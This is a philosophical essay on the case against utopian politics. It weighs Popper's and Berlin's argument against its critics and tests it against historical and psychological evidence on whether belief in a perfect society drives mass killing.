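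Alexander thinks that Popper offered a false choice between solving problems one at a time and rebuilding everything. Some problems are so closely linked that reformers should change several institutions together, which he calls "multifaceted" social engineering. In Gaus's example, a society might start voting on incomes and on public goods at the same time, so that the rich would have less money to control the votes with. This is a good correction to Popper's advice to change one institution at a time. The philosopher William MacAskill has also criticized piecemeal reform for giving too little direction. But a package of reforms makes it harder to tell which part caused a failure, so people who adopt one need critics even more.

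Critics can also help a society notice that its arrangements are better than similar ones but worse than some very different ones. According to the introduction to the symposium on Gaus's book, diverse societies may see more of the alternatives than homogeneous ones do, but their members disagree about what to look for. A government that silences dissenters ends the disagreement but also loses sight of those alternatives.

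### Fixed aims without censorship

Popper's claim that a constant aim requires suppression is too strong. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called for the immediate end of slavery from 1831, when he founded his newspaper, *The Liberator*, until the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in 1865. In that period it was abolitionists who were censored. Southern postmasters refused to deliver their mail, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery.

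Garrison had no power to silence his opponents, so his example alone proves little. The British Parliament had that power. It banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, but it left the slave owners free to argue against both measures and paid them £20 million in compensation.

Abolition differs from the village plan in ways that support Popper's argument. It opposed a concrete evil, and its supporters could disagree about almost everything else, including what should replace the plantations. They didn't need to worry that freed people would want to return to slavery. An aim can stay fixed under free criticism if it is simple and the reasons for it are strong, but a sixty-year blueprint gives people many more reasons to change their minds.

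Constitutions deliberately make some commitments hard to revise. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 goes further and forbids any amendment that would abandon the principle of human dignity. A right to criticize the government helps people discover and correct other mistakes, so protecting it in this way differs from premise 7, though the two can look alike. In the worked example, that right allows the country to switch to the alternative worth 60. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper's central question about politics was how to organize institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage, and he supported balancing the rulers' power against other powers.

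Some entrenched rules don't deserve this defence. The original United States Constitution protected an injustice by barring Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808 and ruling out any amendment to that clause until then. But it was still legal to argue against the clause. Similarly, an American today may campaign to repeal the First Amendment, whose protection of free speech covers that campaign.

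The hardest cases are laws that restrict critics to protect free debate. Germany's constitutional court can ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order, and it banned the Communist Party in 1956. Popper accepted the principle behind such laws because he thought unlimited tolerance of the intolerant would destroy tolerance. A planner could use the same reasoning to close an opposition newspaper. But Popper was concerned with people who answer arguments with guns, a description that fits an armed gang much better than a newspaper editor.

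## Replies from defenders of utopian and ambitious politics

Some defenders of utopia argue that most utopian writers never wanted to impose a blueprint. If so, Popper's case against blueprints would matter much less. Others say that Popper and Berlin overlooked the coercion in their own societies, or the people who go on suffering while reformers proceed cautiously.

### Utopias without blueprints

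In *Picture Imperfect*, Jacoby (2005) complained that critics had stretched the word "utopian" to cover any idea for a future society, however vicious. He noted that one exhibition of utopias included photographs of both an Israeli kibbutz and a Nazi concentration camp. He reserved the word for a tradition that hopes for peace, ease and plenty, and he divided its writers into two groups. Blueprint utopians describe the future in detail. In More's *Utopia*, for example, old and young sit at supper in alternating groups of four and hear an improving book before they talk. Iconoclastic utopians long for a far better society but refuse to describe it, much as Jewish law forbids images of God. Jacoby's leading example is the German philosopher Ernst Bloch, who wrote about music and poetry in *The Spirit of Utopia* (1918) but gave no concrete details of the future.

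The iconoclasts reject premise 2, because they don't claim to know what the best society would be like. But Jacoby says that blueprinters are "by far the largest group" of utopians, and he concedes that their plans often show more desire to dominate than to free anyone.

The majority need a different defence, which is that describing a society is not the same as planning to impose it. The Nation's *Just My Imagination*, a review of Jacoby's book, mentions an English fantasy of 1848 with wholesome puddings and a church pew for every worshipper, whose author was hardly planning to seize power. Charles Fourier, the nineteenth-century French socialist, was more serious about achieving his ideal, but he did so by writing books, badgering possible backers and once supporting an attempt to buy land outside Paris, and nobody had to join. But Fourier never had an army to compel anyone, and Leopold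 notes in *On Marxian Utopophobia* that he wanted people to follow every detail exactly.

The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis reads Thomas More's *Utopia* as a blueprint that readers must accept or reject whole. *In defence of utopia*, an essay written 500 years after the book appeared, argues that More was half joking. "Utopia" means "no place", and the surname of the traveller who describes the island means something like "peddler of nonsense". More, who is a character in his own book, ends by calling some of the islanders' customs absurd but admits that he would like to see many others at home, which suggests that he treated the island as a source of ideas.

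Achterhuis replies that the system in *Utopia* captivated readers, whatever More intended. A few did try to build it. In the 1530s Vasco de Quiroga, a Spanish judge in Mexico and later a bishop, founded communities for indigenous people on More's model. But he was trying to protect them from the colonists, so the case hardly shows that the book led to terror.

Thomas More's Utopians could follow any religion and try to convert others by rational argument, but More himself later persecuted people in defence of the existing church. As Henry VIII's lord chancellor, he banned over a hundred books in his first year, imprisoned booksellers and defended burning heretics. Jacoby sees him as a utopian who turned against utopia when the Reformation frightened him. More could justify all this without appealing to a future society. He was sure he already had the truth and thought that criticism of it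 could only do harm, which is premise 7 applied to the present. His case supports Berlin's fear of certainty, but not the claim that utopias are to blame for it.

Sargent (2006), in *In Defense of Utopia*, also rejects premise 7. He objects to calling utopias "perfect" because the word implies that nothing will change. Edward Bellamy altered his ideal society in a sequel, and H. G. Wells described one that was changing rapidly. Sargent compares a utopia to a photograph, which captures a moment in a society with a past and a future. He thinks utopias become dangerous when people turn them into a system of beliefs, especially when the better life is only for an in-group that may harm everyone else.

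Sargent blames the insistence that one utopia is the only correct way to live. Popper could accept nearly all of this, and Berlin would have said much the same. But Sargent also thinks that every ideology contains a utopia, so the risk of such insistence must be common. Keeping the vision vague does not prevent it, because people who can't say what the good society will look like may still feel sure who is standing in its way. Bloch, for example, would not describe the future, but he defended Stalin's Moscow Trials in the late 1930s.

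### Marx's refusal to describe socialism

Marx and Engels distrusted detailed plans more than Jacoby does. The socialists they called utopian favored such plans. Fourier drew up hourly work schedules for different members of his community, and Robert Owen specified cooling-off periods for divorces. Marx declined to write recipes for what he called the cook-shops of the future. Engels thought socialists could say what would disappear, such as the opposition between town and country, but that prescribing what would replace it was utopian.

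If the argument applies only where there is a blueprint for the final society, it seems a poor fit for the regimes Berlin had in mind, since Lenin, Trotsky and Mao all claimed to follow Marx, who refused to provide one. Leopold finds three reasons for this refusal in Marx and Engels, and thinks all of them fail.

One democratic objection to utopian plans is that they make choices that belong to later generations. Engels said a later generation would settle relations between the sexes for itself and would not care what people in his day thought it should do. Leopold answers that a plan does not stop anyone from choosing. A guidebook may say that no visit to Paris is complete without going up the Eiffel Tower, but a tourist who is afraid of heights can still stay on the ground.

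Another objection to detailed plans is that nobody can know enough about the future. In 1881 a Dutch socialist, Ferdinand Domela Nieuwenhuis, asked Marx about a proposal to discuss what laws socialists should pass once they had won power. Marx called the question a mistake. Before 1789, he said, no one in France had the least idea how the demands of the French middle class would be carried out. Marx therefore rejected a detailed version of premise 2 for a reason close to Popper's own argument that people cannot predict what they will later learn. Leopold replies that inaccurate plans can still be useful. People plan the next fifteen years of their lives, and they would be foolish to stop because a job might appear or a relative might die.

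The remaining reason is that plans are unnecessary. Marx thought the new society was already growing inside capitalism, and he described the workers' task as helping it to be born, which did not require them to design it.

The belief that history is producing the best society can replace a blueprint in the argument. Premise 2 would become the claim that we know the society now developing is the best one, although we can't describe it. A planner who is thinking of deporting the people of a province doesn't need to know how the villages will look afterwards, only that they will be good. He still has a reason to use force, because the new society could fail to emerge, and its success may depend on what he does now. In his view, people who resist are defending an obsolete order, which gives him a version of premise 6. With the other premises unchanged, the argument still permits the deportation.

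Trusting history to bring about the new society makes mistakes harder to notice. If a party promises villages with a school and a doctor, anyone can point out that there is no doctor. Marx expected the new society to carry the "birth marks" of the old one at first, which was reasonable but gives a government an excuse for almost any failure.

Leopold adds that Marx and Engels never explained how satisfactory institutions would emerge without anyone designing them. He thinks it plausible that this neglect of design contributed to some of the twentieth century's disasters, because revolutionaries set out to change everything without thinking hard about what they wanted. Popper blamed too much design instead, but both explanations could apply to the same government. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 with few detailed plans for a socialist economy, and eleven years later Stalin's first five-year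 plan covered the whole country.

Popper attacked belief in laws of history as well as blueprints for an ideal society. Jacoby complains, fairly, that Popper treated the two as the same thing. The argument still works if premise 2 covers certainty about history's direction, but it then counts against many people who never imagined an ideal society in any detail, and not against many who did.

### Coercion in liberal societies

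In *The ‘Authoritarian’ Nature of Utopia*, Goodwin (1982) answered Popper, Talmon and other liberal critics who thought that utopias leave no room for freedom. In an earlier article, translated into Turkish as *Liberallere Karşı Ütopya Düşüncesi*, she had traced the quarrel to incompatible views of knowledge and society. She thought that liberals had largely invented the utopianism they attacked, and that they failed to apply the same scrutiny to their own ideas.

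Jacoby mentions poor people who seized land outside Johannesburg, one of whom pointed out that there was enough space there to make a toilet. If the police clear the land, they use force to uphold a particular idea of how people should own it. The owner's title may be just, but the families still lose the freedom to live there. Any society also needs some compulsion against free riders, such as a man who wants a flood wall to protect his house but won't help pay for it.

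Defenders who make this reply deny that coercion, or having a vision of the good society, sets utopians apart from liberals. They do not show that any of the seven premises is false.

Hiruta (2016), in *An 'Anti-utopian Age'?*, argues that Berlin had such a vision himself, and that the England of his writings was "a half-realised liberal utopia", an idealized picture of a real country. Berlin admitted to a "pro-British bias" and called tolerance, respect for others and a liking for untidiness deeply English. In this picture, the English were too moderate for a Bolshevik revolution and had no humiliation to avenge, because their country had gone eight centuries without invasion or serious defeat. His history of British philosophy went from the empiricists to John Stuart Mill and Bertrand Russell, and treated the idealists in between as followers of German masters. He sympathized with the post-war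 welfare state but wrote little about housing, health or jobs.

Hiruta partly defends Berlin, since he thinks Jacoby was wrong to call Berlin simply anti-utopian. But an idealized picture can hide coercion like that in Kenya, where British officials in the 1950s held tens of thousands of people in camps without trial and usually made them confess to taking a rebel oath before they could leave. Some of the camps were still open in 1958, when Berlin lectured at Oxford on rulers who claim to coerce people for the sake of their real selves.

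The best liberal answer is that critics in Britain could make their government stop. In March 1959 guards at the Hola camp in Kenya beat eleven detainees to death. Members of Parliament, including Enoch Powell from the governing party, attacked the government over the deaths, and it wound the camps down soon afterwards. No one in the Soviet Union could have forced such a debate about Soviet camps. Still, parliamentary criticism was poor protection for Kenyans, who had no vote in British elections and had already spent years in the camps.

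Only liberals who accept limits on what they may do for liberalism can give that answer. Sargent counts American neoconservatives among the utopians who hope to impose their vision on a mostly unwilling world. He also thinks the free-market utopia that followed communism soon became a dystopia for many people. Achterhuis, who had blamed More's successors for totalitarianism, published a book in 2010 about the utopia of the free market, which he admitted had once seduced him. Berlin's warning applies to anyone who thinks that liberal democracy is the final form of society and that no number of deaths is too many to spread it.

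### What caution costs

Berlin thought the best general policy was to keep "a precarious equilibrium" that would prevent desperate situations. This is good advice for people who aren't already in one, but an enslaved worker on a Jamaican sugar estate in 1800 was being harmed by a kind of equilibrium. Berlin's critics object that he counted the victims of ambitious politics more carefully than the victims of leaving things alone.

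Abolition is a hard test for the case for gradual reform because Parliament tried gradual reform first. In 1823, sixteen years after Parliament banned the slave trade, the House of Commons resolved to improve the conditions of the enslaved and free them gradually. It relied largely on the colonial assemblies to carry out reforms such as a ban on whipping women, but planters controlled the assemblies and mostly refused. Elizabeth Heyrick, an English Quaker, called for immediate abolition in an 1824 pamphlet. Tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rose in revolt at the end of 1831, and Parliament passed its abolition law in 1833. Even then, most of the people it freed had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. Some 800,000 people were held in bondage over the fifteen years after 1823, a total of more than ten million person-years.

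Popper could reply that Heyrick followed his advice better than the Commons did, because she attacked a concrete evil directly. Piecemeal reform need not be slow. Berlin, too, put slavery among the practices that people should condemn without compromise, and Jones, who opposes utopian violence, accepts that people may fight to end slavery.

The abolitionists also didn't need the dangerous premises, such as the belief in one best society or in a future good large enough to outweigh any harm. Their claim that nobody may own another person is a claim about rights, so it contradicts premise 5. They also didn't have to guess what the victims really wanted, as premise 6 allows a planner to do, because the victims were alive and many had tried to escape. A planner who appeals to people not yet born has much weaker evidence of what they want. The harm done by inaction can therefore justify drastic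 change without justifying unlimited coercion.

Abolition is still a hard case for Popper's belief that people can agree fairly easily on the worst evils. The enslaved agreed, but the planters insisted that their workers were content, and for a long time Parliament listened mainly to the planters. Before people can fight an evil, some of them have to recognize it as one and see that the world could do without it. Sargent thinks utopias help with this, and compares them to a funfair mirror in reverse, which shows a distorted society what it could look like. One of his examples is Bartolomé de Las Casas, the Spanish friar who defended the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Las Casas is also a warning, because he at first proposed bringing in enslaved Africans to spare the indigenous peoples. He came to regret this bitterly, which was possible only because he remained willing to question his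 own view.

The historian Samuel Moyn argues more broadly, in a 2023 book, that Berlin, Popper and other Cold War liberals betrayed liberalism's own hopes. According to *Liberalism against Itself*, a review by the political theorist Patrick Deneen in American Affairs, Moyn thinks that earlier liberals believed in progress and in helping people live the highest kind of life. In his account, the Cold War liberals gave this up because the Soviet Union claimed the same inheritance, and they treated Rousseau, Hegel and Marx as enemies. Moyn thinks the narrower liberalism they left behind prepared the way for market-minded governments that tolerated great inequality.

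Jacoby offers some evidence that liberals once hoped for more. Berlin owed much of his distinction between two kinds of liberty to Benjamin Constant, who believed in human perfectibility and denounced slavery as a deputy in the French parliament. Berlin's favorite quotation was Immanuel Kant's remark that nothing straight can come from the crooked timber of humanity. It comes from an essay in which Kant looked forward to a perfect civil constitution and observed that trees in a forest grow straight because they compete for light. He thought a good social order could do something similar for people.

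In the Netherlands, the argument against utopias seems to have lowered political ambitions. As *In defence of utopia* recounts, the Dutch Labour Party thinker Paul Kalma drew on Popper in 1988 when he urged his party to give up socialist ideology. The next year the party leader, Wim Kok, said there was no alternative to the existing kind of society. In 1995, as prime minister, Kok quoted Kalma at length and described shedding ideology as liberating. Popper's argument may have been more a convenient justification than a cause, since communism was collapsing and parties elsewhere were moving the same way.

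Deneen, who wants to bury both kinds of liberalism, thinks Moyn is unfair to people who had good reason to be afraid, having seen what regimes did when they thought they could remake human beings. He finds their response understandable and even admirable. This is a fair defence of their motives, but it doesn't show that they had to give up as much as they did, and their argument didn't require it. Popper wanted a guaranteed income for everybody. Crooked Timber's *Back to Berlin* (2011) proposes a "feasible utopia" in which all people have enough room and resources to pursue their own different ends, and this proposal depends on none of the seven premises. Moyn's charge is therefore stronger against the political mood that Berlin and Popper encouraged than against their reasoning.

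### Demanding ideals and the right to rule

Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, argues that an ideal of justice isn't false just because people will never live up to it, though even a liberal who wants large reforms may think it a mistake to aim at such an ideal. He says that he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he isn't going to. In the same way, a society may be able to meet a standard of justice that it never will. Selfishness is no excuse either. If Bill can't bring himself to take his rubbish to the kerb, he still ought to do it, and the same would be true if everybody were like Bill.

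Estlund separates the truth of an ideal from the question of what to do about it, which may make it less alarming to hold all of humanity to a standard that it will always fail. Suppose that a just village would keep its grain in a common store, and that each family would take only what it needed. If the families will in fact take more, the store will be empty by February. It can then be true both that they ought to build the store and take only what they need, and that they shouldn't build it, because they will take more.

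A planner might propose to build the store and post armed guards. The ideal doesn't settle whether that is right, since it describes villagers who behave justly without guards. Premises 2 and 3 together seem to imply that knowing what the best society is gives someone a reason to bring it about by force. Estlund has shown that it doesn't, but he hasn't shown that force would be wrong, since posting guards might be better than letting the villagers go hungry.

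Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's skill. To someone who claims to know best, Estlund replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that even if the pope really knew God's will, it wouldn't follow that anyone could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

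Estlund thus grants premise 2, at least for the sake of argument, and rejects premises 5 and 6. He holds that a good result is not enough to justify coercion, and that the refusal of a person who is merely mistaken still counts. He thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Qualified views exclude those that are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one race may rule another, but include many that are false.

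The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He has a point, since majorities can be ignorant and cruel, but Estlund doesn't rely on numbers alone. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people partly because the evidence and cross-examination make it more reliable than a coin toss. A jailer who is privately sure that a convicted man is innocent may not simply let him go, even if the jailer is right.

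A more serious worry is that someone has to decide which views are crazy or vicious. A planner who accepts premise 6 already says that his opponents are mistaken or malicious, and he could use Estlund's language to dismiss them. That would be a misuse, because Estlund doesn't disqualify people just for being wrong. In practice, the protection depends on courts and voters who can tell a mistaken view from a crazy or vicious one and are free to say so.

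### Nozick's many communities

The American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people could pursue utopias without anyone imposing one, and he rejected premise 1 in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) quotes his view that it is impossible to realize all social and political goods at once, and explains that people differ too much for one world to be best for everybody.

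He reached his alternative through a thought experiment, which Bader sets out in *The framework for utopia*. In it, you can create any world you like, together with the people in it. They have the same power, so anyone who can imagine a better world may leave for it. If you design a world in which everyone serves you, they will soon leave. A world lasts only if none of its members can imagine another lasting world where they would rather live. Since people want different things, there will be many such worlds.

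Nozick thought that a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, should provide the framework within which they form, join and leave communities. Some communities might hold all property in common, and others might live by strict religious rules. Under this arrangement, Fourier could set up his community if he found enough volunteers.

Nozick's framework itself needs force, because some people will not leave others alone. He called people who want to force everyone into one kind of community "imperialistic utopians", as Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* notes. A state that stops them coerces them, but only to keep them from coercing others. In a later book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he held that ethics has several layers and that a society may enforce only the one that requires respect for other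 people's negative rights.

Leaving is much easier in the thought experiment than in life. Suppose a woman gives her savings to a farming commune she joins. Ten years later she wants to move to a city, but she has no money, and her children and friends are on the farm. She stays, and the commune looks as stable as if she loved it. Bader points out that stability is a sign of a good community only when people lose nothing by leaving and nobody forces them to stay. Children have even less choice, because they grow up in communities their parents picked.

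Bader concludes that none of Nozick's arguments establishes that the minimal state is the right framework. One could keep Nozick's many communities and add a larger state that pays for every child's schooling and gives a woman who leaves her community enough money to start again. That would make her freedom to leave more real, but it would require taxes that Nozick considered unjust. His communities may share everything among their members, but they can't tax a rich neighbor who has decided not to join.

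## Whether utopian belief has in fact caused mass violence

Most of the communities Nozick hoped to see would never have hurt anyone, but Berlin was worried about believers who take over a state. On the causal reading, he made the historical claim that rulers who are certain of a perfect final society tend to use great violence to reach it. If their beliefs cause the violence, these rulers should kill more than rulers who face similar problems without such beliefs, so a list of murderous rulers with utopian beliefs can't establish the claim by itself.

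### The worst atrocities since 1800

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* appeared in February 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The essay is mainly about what fanatics might do with advanced AI, but it begins by counting the dead of the past two centuries. It defines ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence.

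They found 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten deadliest account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of these ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. Of the other two, they attribute King Leopold's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to rivalry between states.

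For events with more than 500,000 deaths, they also classified the deaths by who was responsible. They attributed 174 million deaths, or 69%, to fanatical actors and 40 million, or 16%, to non-fanatical actors. Totalitarian regimes caused 138 million of the 174 million. Democracies caused less than 3% of all the deaths.

The authors say they aren't historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. They counted the Second World War as three atrocities, although it could be counted as one. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the fanatical cases from eight to seven. They claim only that fanaticism was among the few most important causes in each case.

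The estimate that fanatics caused 69% of the deaths counted excludes famines judged unintended, including about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in British India. Adding both would lower the fanatics' share to about 66% if the Great Leap counts as fanatical, and to about 56% if it doesn't.

But the Great Leap is also one of the cases that best fit Popper's argument. Mao expected the new communes to multiply harvests, and local officials reported the harvests he wanted. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in July 1959, Mao dismissed him, silencing a critic who might have saved many lives. The famine, which Mao had not intended, continued for about two more years.

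A bigger problem for the causal reading is that the essay does not measure the beliefs Berlin described. Of the three features in its definition of fanaticism, certainty resembles premises 2 and 7, and dividing people into good and evil is a harsher version of premise 6. But the third, willingness to use any means, is the argument's first conclusion. It is not very surprising that people who would use any means did most of the killing, and it would be more informative to learn that people who were certain of a perfect society did. The essay describes fanatics as expecting their victory to bring about a utopia, but its definition doesn't require this, so a movement could have all three features and want only revenge.

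In 1965–66, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists, with American encouragement. When an Indonesian reader raised the case in the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame. That may be right, but the killers were trying to destroy an enemy, and they didn't need a vision of the final society to take part. The case supports the essay's claim about fanaticism but not Berlin's claim about perfection.

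Another reader of the same essay doubted that ideology was the main cause of wars of conquest, citing the Mongol conquests. The reader compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. The reply was that some atrocities, such as the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution, would plausibly not have happened without fanaticism.

There is evidence that the beliefs were more than excuses rulers made up afterwards. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power. Lenin wrote in 1913 that Marxist doctrine was "omnipotent because it is true". But this evidence comes from the earlier beliefs of people who became killers. Many other Marxists were as sure as Lenin was and never killed anyone.

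### Utopias of race and nation

The historian Eric Weitz made the utopian aim central to *A Century of Genocide* (2003), which compares the Soviet Union under Lenin and Stalin, Nazi Germany, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and Bosnia in the 1990s. The rulers in these cases pursued what he called "utopias of race and nation" (quoted in Leader Maynard, *Ideology and Mass Killing*, 2022). Weitz thought they wanted to create a homogeneous society and turned to mass killing in times of war and upheaval.

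This brings in the Nazis, whom Talmon left out, but it changes the argument. Berlin's ruler kills to create a society that everyone will enjoy, and would gladly reach it without killing anybody. A racial utopia has no place for its victims, so getting rid of them is part of the aim. The Holocaust is therefore poor evidence that a noble goal removes the limits on what people will do to reach it, and better evidence that people with a murderous goal will carry it out if they get the chance.

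Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge fit Berlin's version more closely, because communism promised a good life to everyone who remained. The Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's capital within days of capturing it in April 1975 and then abolished money and markets. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes a Khmer Rouge slogan that their organization "cannot make mistakes".

### Killing as a strategy

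The political scientist Benjamin Valentino explains mass killing as a strategy. In a passage quoted by Leader Maynard, he calls it "an instrumental policy" that leaders use to pursue their most important objectives and counter the threats they consider most dangerous. For example, a government fighting guerrillas may massacre villagers to deprive the guerrillas of food and information, even if it has no vision of a perfect society.

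Valentino's explanation challenges Berlin less than it first appears to, because both describe leaders who kill as a means to an end. Valentino counts "radical communization" among the goals that can lead to mass killing, so he allows that the end may be utopian. He rejects the idea that leaders kill in a purposeless frenzy, but Berlin never held that view.

Jonathan Leader Maynard, who teaches international politics at King's College London, agrees that mass killing is a strategy but doubts that circumstances alone can make it look like a good one. In 1915 the Ottoman government feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia. Most Armenians did not, and the government could have protected itself in less extreme ways. Other European empires had similar fears about their minorities but did not try to annihilate them. He concludes that the Ottoman leaders' beliefs about Armenians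 made genocide seem like a sensible response.

He developed this view by studying four very different campaigns: Stalin's repression, the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, the massacres in Guatemala's civil war, and the Rwandan genocide. Stalin's repression is an easy case for the view that ideology matters, but a hard one for his claim that security fears matter more than revolutionary goals. The Allied bombing and the Guatemalan massacres are hard cases for the importance of ideology because many scholars explain them as ordinary, if brutal, attempts to win a war.

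In all four, he found that people justified the killing with similar ideas about security. Several of these closely resemble premises of the argument about final societies.

| Hardline idea | Nearest premise |
|---|---|
| The civilians are a threat | 6 (those who refuse are malicious) |
| They are guilty of serious crimes | 6 |
| They are not really part of our community | None |
| Killing them is dutiful, tough and soldierly | None |
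| The violence will bring great benefits later | 4 (the goal is worth any cost) |
| There is no real alternative | 3 (the goal requires force) |

None of the six mentions a perfect society. People who accept them want to protect the state or community they already have, or think they have. In King's College London's *New book examines the factors that drive people to commit atrocity* (2022), Leader Maynard calls mass killings, with very few exceptions, "security-centric strategies". He thinks even Stalin's terror was an attempt to secure the Soviet state against imagined threats rather than a step in a long-standing plan to transform society. He names Popper and Berlin among the early writers who put too much weight on extraordinary goals.

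Most people who carry out mass killings aren't devoted to a utopian goal. In Just Security's *Extremist Ideologies and the Roots of Mass Atrocities*, Leader Maynard notes that many participants in the Great Terror of 1936–38 had little understanding of Marxism, though they generally accepted the government's story about class enemies and foreign plots. The Soviet poet Konstantin Simonov later recalled that he hadn't doubted the victims' guilt, because otherwise what was happening made no sense. Others went along because of orders, pressure from their comrades or the chance to get rich.

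This is not a strong objection to the causal reading, which requires only that the people giving the orders believe in the final society. But Leader Maynard's evidence about the leaders also counts against that reading. The Nazis did not come to power with a clear plan of extermination, and their decisions were often haphazard. Nor is utopian belief necessary for killing civilians on a huge scale, since the Allied commanders who bombed Hamburg and Tokyo were defending countries whose citizens disagreed about what a good society would be.

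### How both accounts could be right

Leader Maynard's four main cases can't show how much utopian belief raises the risk of mass killing, because mass killing happened in all of them. He also discusses crises that ended without it, but none as a full case study.

Suppose that 1,000 crises occur under ordinary governments and 1% of them lead to mass killing, while 20 occur under utopian governments and 20% of those do. Ordinary governments would then account for ten mass killings and utopian governments for four. Someone who studied all fourteen would correctly conclude that most were unrelated to utopian belief, even though a crisis was twenty times as likely to lead to mass killing under a utopian government as under an ordinary one.

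If the utopian killings were, on average, ten times as deadly as the others, they would account for 80% of the deaths. This could explain why researchers who look for what mass killings have in common point to fear, while those who count deaths put more weight on fanaticism. These numbers are invented, but real death tolls are also very uneven. The ten worst atrocities since 1800 account for about two-thirds of the deaths.

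Fear about security can also result from utopian policy. In the early 1930s the Soviet government drove peasants it called kulaks off their land in order to collectivize farming. In 1937 it ordered the secret police to round up "former kulaks", among others, and shot many of them as enemies of the state. The order was about security, but the state had good reason to expect these people to hate it only because it had already ruined them. Leader Maynard allows for this when he says that what people want to secure depends on their view of what their community is for. Marcuse attributed Stalin's terror to forced industrialization in a hostile world, but that doesn't explain why the government also needed to abolish private farming.

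Certainty can create fear more directly, because planners who can't doubt the plan look for culprits when it fails. In early 1959, when the harvest turned out to be much smaller than Chinese officials had reported, they accused peasants of hiding grain. A researcher who read only the accusations would see a government worried about its enemies, and might miss the belief that led it to look for them.

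### Believers who wait

Religious believers who expect a perfect world soon are an obvious group for testing whether certainty about one makes people violent. Pew Research Center's *Jesus Christ's Return to Earth* (2010) reports that 41% of Americans, and 58% of white evangelical Christians, thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. The survey covered 1,546 adults, but only one of its two groups answered this question, according to the Social Science Research Council. A similar survey in 1999 found 44%. If the 2010 sample was representative, nearly 100 million American adults held this belief.

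A Pew Research Center survey (2022) found that roughly 40% of American adults thought the end times had begun, although only one in ten expected Jesus to return in their lifetime. As Jones points out in *Limiting the Dangers of Utopian Hope*, almost all such believers live peacefully with their neighbors.

To explain this, Jones cites Frances Flannery, who studies apocalyptic terrorism. She divides eschatology, or beliefs about the end of the world, into passive and active kinds. Passive believers wait for God to bring about the new world, while active believers think they must eliminate evil and create the new world themselves. Flannery calls active eschatology one of the clearest signs that a group will be violent. Even in the Book of Revelation, which is full of slaughter, believers are meant to leave nearly all the killing to God and accept martyrdom.

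Passive believers may accept that a perfect world is possible and worth more than anything on earth, but they reject premise 3 because they don't think human force can bring it about. Some also reject part of premise 6. Roger Williams, who founded Rhode Island in the seventeenth century, thought most of his neighbors were damned and told them so. He still wanted them to have religious freedom, because he thought that anyone might be converted and that persecution would corrupt the church.

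Marxists differed in the same way. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German socialism before the First World War, was sure that capitalism would give way to socialism, and this gave him a reason to be patient. He thought that his party could no more make the revolution happen than its opponents could prevent it, and he later condemned the Bolsheviks' terror.

Flannery's distinction only partly explains violence. Many nineteenth-century American Protestants thought Christians would bring about the millennium through their own work, and they founded schools and temperance societies to do so. They were active but not violent. If "active" means being ready to eliminate evil people by force, it is not surprising that active groups are violent. The distinction is most useful when it separates people who think the perfect world depends on them from people who don't, but then a further belief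 that force is necessary has to explain the violence.

The existence of millions of peaceful believers also doesn't show that the belief is harmless. Suppose one in ten million people kills for a cause, and a certain belief raises this to one in a million. The belief would multiply the risk by ten, yet 99.9999% of believers would still never kill anyone. Testing whether it is dangerous would require comparing believers with similar people who don't share it. The polls are good evidence that expecting a perfect world rarely turns private citizens into killers, but much weaker evidence about what the same belief does to a dictator, who, unlike ordinary believers, has an army and secret police.

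### What psychologists have found

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in history, but only on a small scale. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies of what happens when people imagine an ideal society. In the first, people who thought more about utopias were more inclined to criticize their own society and to want to change it, and also to use utopias as an escape from it. In the second, prompting some participants to think about a utopia made them more willing to criticize society and try to change it. The third suggested that the effect comes from imagining the ideal first and then comparing the present society with it.

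These results favor Sargent and other defenders of utopia, who think that imagining a better society helps people see what is wrong with their own. But people often don't act on their stated intentions, and imagining an ideal society for a few minutes doesn't convince participants that they know the only right one. In a follow-up, *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues considered the content of people's utopias and suggested that it probably affects how much a utopia motivates them.

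Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, studies moral conviction, the feeling that an issue is a matter of right and wrong and not just of preference. A person can feel this about abortion without picturing an ideal society. According to the university's *Political left, right both inspired by utopian hopes*, she and her colleagues asked people about same-sex marriage and about carrying concealed guns on college campuses. Those who saw these as moral issues were more willing to vote, donate money and volunteer, whichever side they were on. The benefits they hoped for, not the harms they feared, explained this willingness. *Utopian Hopes or Dystopian Fears?*, the paper that reports the research, therefore contrasts with Leader Maynard's account, which explains mass killing mainly by fear.

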